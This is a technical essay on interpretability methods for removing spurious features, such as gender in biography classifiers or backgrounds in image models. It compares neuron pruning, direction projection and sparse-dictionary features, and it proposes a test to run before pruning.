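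A side experiment is more useful for judging the neuron row. Each ordinary dictionary was cut to its first 4,096 features, an eighth of its size, and the edit was repeated. The smaller dictionaries gave accuracies of 80.5 percent for profession, 68.2 for gender and 48.6 for the worst group. This implies 98.7 percent in the common groups and 62.3 in the rare ones, not far from the neurons' 98.7 and 52.3. Retraining on the biased data did not help. The truncated dictionaries presumably failed because many of the gender features were missing, not because the remaining ones were more mixed. Results like the neurons' can therefore arise without polysemantic units, because the edit misses most of the spurious feature.

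### Is the task too easy?

Gender in a biography is mostly a matter of a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". That makes it an unusually easy spurious feature to find. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the Pythia experiment with dictionaries in fewer places:

| Where the edit removed gender features | Profession accuracy |
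|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embeddings and all five layers | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| All five layers, without the embeddings | 84% |
| Last two of the five layers | 81% |
| Residual stream after the fifth layer, with one newer SAE | 90% |

Critics of the experiment found that ablating only the 10 embedding features among the original 55 worked nearly as well as ablating all 55. Profession accuracy was 85.6 percent and worst-group accuracy was 72.3 percent, compared with 88.5 and 76.0 percent for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 percent.

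An embedding depends only on the word itself, and the embedding dictionary used about three features per word on average, so removing its feature for "she" is close to deleting the word from the text. Removing a neuron at that point could not have the same effect, because a word's vector generally uses many of the 512 coordinates, and every other word uses them too. The comparison therefore favors the dictionary largely because the dictionary amounts to a list of words.

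The critics also removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a probe on the first layers of Pythia-70M. The probe reached 93.7 percent for profession and 89.2 percent in the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining and requires no dictionary. The same deletion gave 86.5 percent with the probe in its original position. In another model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7 percent, so the task barely requires a language model.

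De-Arteaga and colleagues had much less success with a similar deletion, but their classifiers had to tell 28 occupations apart, which is far harder than telling a nurse from a professor. Once the pronouns are gone, the nurse-professor probe relies on words such as "hospital" and "tenure", which predict the label better than the remaining subtle signs of gender.

The critics argue that Bias in Bios, like any other simple dataset, is a bad place to test a method such as SHIFT, but they do not conclude that SHIFT itself is bad. They acknowledge that later studies got promising results on harder data, though they still consider those settings fairly artificial. They would like to see tests on a pair of concepts that matters for safety, such as whether a model that scores answers rewards correctness or flattery.

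Karvonen and colleagues also tested architects and journalists, and the Amazon reviews that SAEBench later used. The spurious feature in the reviews is sentiment, which appears in far more words than gender does, so deleting a short list of words would presumably not be enough. For architects and journalists in Pythia-70M, the best dictionary raised profession accuracy from 63 to 88 percent and lowered the classifier's agreement with gender from 86 to 53 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, their probes relied mainly on profession, so they reversed the task and removed profession to improve gender classification. Gender accuracy rose from 64 to 83 percent for professors and nurses, and from 69 to 94 percent for architects and journalists.

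These are the best results from many dictionaries, so an engineer should not expect to match them on the first attempt. They still make it less likely that SHIFT works only on one pair of professions. They can't settle whether dictionary features beat neurons, because the experiments were meant to rank SAEs against one another and had no baseline with neurons or directions.

### What a fair three-way test would need

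A fair test would remove the same spurious feature from the same classifier by pruning units, by projecting out directions and by removing dictionary features, and keep everything else equal. Several details matter:

- **Place.** All three edits should act on the same activations. One dictionary at one point was enough for Karvonen and colleagues, so this is feasible. The test should cover both the residual stream and the values just after a nonlinearity, where units have a better chance. Repeating the pruning after a random rotation, as Darbinyan and colleagues did, would show whether the axes matter.
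- **Information.** Each method should get the same labelled examples. Reading features without balanced labels, as SHIFT does, needs a separate comparison, because projecting out gender requires them.
- **Strength.** The number of units, directions or features should rise until each edit brings the match with gender down to the same level, say 55 percent. Profession accuracy at that level is then a fair measure of collateral damage. Fixing the number at 55 for everyone is not.
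- **Controls.** All three should use the same replacement value and the same refit, alongside a control that only refits and one that only deletes words.
- **Scores.** The test should report the accuracies of all four groups and of a newly trained gender probe.

The starting classifier must also be trained carefully. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger training batches alone made a probe on Gemma-2-2B almost ignore gender. Its accuracy on gender was under 55 percent, which would have left little for any method to remove.

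The table by Marks and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because it includes a method based on directions. *Concept bottleneck probing* takes the model's vectors for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and describes each biography only by its similarity to each keyword. In Pythia, a probe trained on those 20 numbers reached 83.3 percent for profession, 60.1 for gender and 67.7 for the worst group, which was better than the neurons and worse than SHIFT. In Gemma it reached 90.2, 50.1 and 86.7, which was better than SHIFT without its retraining step. But this method keeps chosen directions and discards everything else. The table has no row for projecting out a gender direction, which is the edit an engineer would want to compare with the other two.

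## When units are a good enough basis

Marks and colleagues compared dictionary features with coordinates that no nonlinearity acts on, so these units were unlikely to do well. Units that directly follow a nonlinearity have done much better in later tests.

### Circuits made of neurons

A transformer's feed-forward block, or MLP, expands the residual stream into a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and shrinks the result with a matrix called the down-projection. The *MLP activations*, the values just before the down-projection, have a privileged basis, but the *MLP outputs*, the values just after it, do not.

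Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used the subject-verb agreement test from Marks and colleagues, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons by their influence on the choice of verb on 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 other pairs. The top-ranked neurons form a *circuit*, which they scored on two scales where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with everything ablated.

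- *Faithfulness* is the performance that remains when the researchers fix all neurons outside the circuit at their averages. It should be close to 1.
- *Completeness* is the performance that remains when they fix the circuit's own neurons instead. It should be close to 0.

With the same ranking method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The ratio was much the same in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

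A better ranking method, RelP, made the circuits even smaller. It needs only one gradient, while integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used, needed ten here. RelP treats the attention pattern, the normalisation factor and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants at the values they take on the given input, which makes most of the network linear. Llama's MLPs still multiply two readings of the input, g and u. Multiplying each reading by its gradient and adding the results gives gu + ug, twice the true output, so RelP halves the gradient there. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE features from the same blocks.

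Marks and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance of Pythia-70M. The two results differ in the model, the coordinates and the ranking method. Arora and colleagues changed the coordinates and the ranking method separately within one model, and their results show that both matter. It is still unclear how much the model matters. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons and Pythia-70M has about 12,000, so a feature in Llama may be more likely to have a dedicated neuron.

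### What else the 200 neurons carry

A small circuit shows that few neurons are needed for agreement, but not that those neurons do nothing else. The ranking and the test both used only agreement sentences, so neither would have excluded a neuron that also responds to chess openings.

Some of the top neurons clearly respond to more than one kind of text. Arora and colleagues describe one in layer 19 that activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another, in layer 30, activates positively at the end of English phrases joined by "and" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Each neuron's two responses are at least related by grammatical number, but pruning the neuron would remove both.

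Pruning is also a larger edit than the one in this experiment. Each member of the circuit is a neuron at one position in the sentence, such as the noun or the word before the verb, whereas pruning holds the neuron's activation constant at every position in every text.

A single neuron can still have a large effect on a model's answers. To answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to identify the state and then its capital. Scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The neuron is therefore a good candidate for an edit aimed at naming capitals, though the experiment did not test what else would change.

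### Dictionary features that match single neurons

Some dictionary features turn out to be neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a feed-forward block. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

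Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active far more often than other features. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of all feature activity ranged from 58 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. In early layers, their share was often close to zero.

Neuron features also seem to be the most reliable part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and almost half of those were neuron features. They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output, with that of the real block. In one late layer, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its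 neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the remaining features. If a spurious feature in a late layer corresponds to a neuron feature, removing it from the dictionary is similar to pruning the neuron.

Neurons are clean only when strongly active, so pruning a neuron also removes weaker, more mixed activity that removing just its feature would leave in place. In automated tests, neurons scored about as high for consistency as transcoder features on examples with the highest activations, but noticeably lower on examples from the full range of activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active only a third as often as its neuron.

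An engineer could limit the damage by fixing a neuron only when its activation passes a threshold, or only when the activation has a particular sign. In the gated MLPs of these models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as two features. Limiting the edit to one sign would spare the Spanish and Portuguese verbs in the layer 19 example. Nobody seems to have tried either restriction on a spurious feature, and a threshold would leave any weak traces of that feature in place.

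Neurons are a poor basis for rare and specific features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neuron separated text with the phrase from other text almost perfectly, with an average probe score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet close to 0 percent of the text that most activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase, compared with 75.6 percent for transcoder features. A high probe score is therefore no evidence that a neuron represents only one feature. In another example, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were cleaner.

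Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge limits to their findings. The number of neuron features depends on how the transcoder was trained, and their measures of interpretability are all automated. Their main results cover dense models with up to 27 billion parameters, in which every neuron is used for every word. Many newer models activate only some of their blocks for each word. In one of these, neurons matched the two-word phrases in 20 percent of cases, possibly because it has many more neurons.

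### Training a network to have cleaner units

Developers can train a network to have clean units instead of searching for them in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

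For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. At the same task performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it had 12 nodes and nine connections. One of its neurons detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double.

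This is not an easy way to repair existing classifiers. Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions, though less so than in ordinary models.

Critics later replicated the main result on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. They searched for a circuit that would answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a task the model had no reason to learn. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". Some units also changed their role. One seemed to detect questions in the pruned model but did not in the intact one.

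They also tested sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The examples used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so the second name also revealed the answer. Many of the resulting circuits almost never chose correctly when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 percent of the time. The search had apparently selected circuits that relied on the second name. An engineer who chooses units by their accuracy on biased data can introduce a spurious feature in the same way.

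The critics set units to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Arora and colleagues' circuits are probably less exposed to this problem, because they ranked neurons by influence instead of searching directly for the set with the best score. A stricter test would ablate random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit, since ablating all of them at once can produce the right answer through effects that happen to cancel.

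### Units in image networks

Earlier evidence that units matter in image networks comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the regions where each unit in a convolutional network was active with the outlines of labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. When they applied random rotations to the layer, the number of distinct concepts that had a matching unit fell steeply, although rotation doesn't change how much information a layer holds. Concepts therefore lined up with the units far better than with arbitrary axes, as the bird features in Darbinyan and colleagues' ResNet-50 did.

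*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) relied on this alignment to find spurious features. It used the units just before the classifier in an ImageNet network trained to resist small adversarial changes. For each class, people looked at the images that most activated an important unit and judged whether the unit responded to the object or to something else, such as the background. These labels depend on the strongest activations, where mixed units are most likely to appear to respond to a single feature. Each label also applies to only one class. A unit that responds to water is spurious for a waterbird but legitimate for a lake, so pruning it for every class would be a mistake in a network that has to recognise both.

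### Published successes with pruning

NeuronTune is the clearest case in which pruning helped a classifier with a spurious feature. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and CelebA, with the gains described earlier, and on two text datasets. In one text dataset, the classifier predicts whether two sentences contradict each other, and the spurious feature is negation. In the other, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is mentions of demographic groups. The table compares worst-group accuracy after a refit alone with worst-group accuracy after two versions of pruning, which use different data to choose the units.

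| | Refit only | Units chosen on training data | Units chosen on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.7% | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 58.5% | 83.1% |
| Contradictions | 63.4% | 42.0% | 72.1% |
| Toxic comments | 81.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

Pruning units chosen on the training data gave worse results than not pruning on three of the four datasets, though those text results varied a lot between runs. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised patterns in the training data. NeuronTune also needs misclassified examples, and there are few of these when a network classifies nearly every training example correctly.

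These results do not show that the pruned units represented only spurious features. Zheng and colleagues say that a unit they prune may also represent other features, and their proof that the method helps assumes that every unit responds about equally to the spurious and legitimate parts of the input. The results also do not separately measure how much of the spurious feature was removed and how much the legitimate feature was damaged, which would require new probes for both features.

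Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, came closer to separating them. They found that the ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. They removed the channels in an early layer, just after a ReLU, that responded most to text, and tested the model on eight classes of truck.

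| | Original photographs | Same photographs with a logo added |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| After pruning | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The column with logos mainly tests whether pruning removed the feature, and the column without them tests whether it damaged anything else. Adding the same kind of logo to every image also breaks the logo's correlation with the class. Pruning passed both tests, but a classifier can stop being misled by logos while information about text remains in the layer, and a test on eight classes of truck doesn't measure how the edit affects the many other things CLIP recognises. CLIP was also less accurate on fish when the photographs contained people (83.8 percent instead of 86.5), but Kauffmann and colleagues report no pruned version for that task. A few channels in an early layer would be less likely to capture people than printed letters, because people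 vary far more in appearance.

Another experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues shows that the right coordinates need not be units. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compared each image, pixel by pixel, with similar images of intact products. Its errors came partly from fine-grained noise. When they switched to a smoother method of shrinking the images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The noise is spread over all pixels, so pruning a set of pixels could not remove it, but it occupies only the image's high frequencies. Blurring the image removes those frequencies, and it raised the detector's F1 score after the switch from 0.80 to 0.93.

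### Conditions that favour units

Pruning is most likely to work on units just after a nonlinearity. In language models, the evidence for neurons that each represent a single feature is strongest in the middle and late layers. Image networks may be different, because simple visual patterns such as printed letters can have their own channels in early layers, where a background like "water" is harder to isolate.

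The feature should also be common in the data used to train the layer. In the toy models, common features got their own units, while rare ones shared units. In real models, two-word phrases, which are individually rare, also share units. A spurious feature is usually common in the biased dataset, but pretraining on other data may have already determined how the network represents it.

A few units must then hold nearly all of the feature. The French neuron in the largest Pythia model, which was safe to prune but hardly mattered, did not meet this condition.

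Finally, those units should encode little that the task needs. They can still be polysemantic if their other features matter little to the task, as a response to lipstick does for a bird classifier.

### A test before pruning

An engineer can judge the first two conditions from the architecture and the data, but has to measure the other two. The following test combines methods from several papers and is not an established procedure. It requires some held-out images labeled for the spurious feature.

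1. **Estimate the direction.** Subtract the average activations without the spurious feature from the average with it, separately within each class, so that the label does not tilt the result. Average the differences and scale the result to length one. Call it w.
2. **Count the units.** Calculate the *participation ratio* of w, which is 1/(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …).
3. **Compare two probes.** Train a probe for the spurious feature on the best k units and another on the whole layer.
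4. **Prune and probe again.** Fix the k units at their averages. On balanced data, train new probes for both the spurious and the legitimate feature, and compare them with probes trained before the edit.
5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the fourth step with k random units that are about as active, and with w projected out instead.

The participation ratio estimates how many units share a direction. If m units share it equally, each squared entry is 1/m, the fourth powers add up to 1/m, and the ratio is m. For the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier two-unit illustration, the ratio is 1/(0.41 + 0.13), or about 1.9. For a random direction in 512 units, it is about 171 rather than 512 because the entries are unequal.

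The probes are needed because a feature that can be read from a few units may also be held in others. The next table again uses the 512-unit layer, with water and land images equally common and six standard deviations of noise apart. A probe on the whole layer is right 99.9 percent of the time. The first two rows assume that the five or ten units share the feature equally.

| Where the feature is | Participation ratio | Probe on best five units | New probe after pruning them |
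|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in five units | 6 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 90% in ten units | 12 | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Spread at random | 171 | 81% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, the five-unit probe is almost as good as the full one, yet pruning those five units barely affects what a new probe can recover. An engineer who stopped after the third step would expect the edit to work. Only the first row is promising, and even there a new probe recovers much of the water feature. Pruning more units would leave less of it to recover but would do increasing damage to everything else.

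The participation ratio can also mislead by itself, so it helps to calculate how many units hold 90 percent of a direction's squared length too. Suppose one unit holds half of the squared length and the other 511 share the rest at random. The ratio is about 4, but removing 90 percent of the squared length takes about 160 units.

Noise causes the opposite error, making a shift in one unit look spread across many. For example, the background might shift only one unit in a layer of 2,048, by six standard deviations. With groups the size of those in the Waterbirds training set, small random errors in the other units would together make up about a quarter of the estimate's squared length. The ratio would rise only from 1 to about 1.8, but the number of units needed to account for 90 percent of the squared length would rise from 1 to more than 350. Repeating the estimate on random halves of the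 images shows which large entries are stable.

The controls help explain why pruning failed. If projecting out w removes the spurious feature with little damage and pruning does not, units are the wrong basis for this feature, and projection is the better edit. If both edits damage the legitimate feature, the two features probably overlap in the layer itself, or the estimate of w includes some of the legitimate one. If pruning random units does as much damage as pruning the chosen ones, the damage comes mainly from the number of units pruned rather than the choice of units.

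Pruning can also disturb images without the spurious feature less than projection does, an advantage these probes do not detect. Like a dictionary feature, a unit that follows a ReLU may be zero whenever the spurious feature is absent, so setting it to zero leaves the activations for those images unchanged, whereas projection changes them. To check this, an engineer can count how many predictions each edit changes on images without the feature. The comparison should use zero ablation, because fixing a usually inactive unit at its average would change the activations for those images too.
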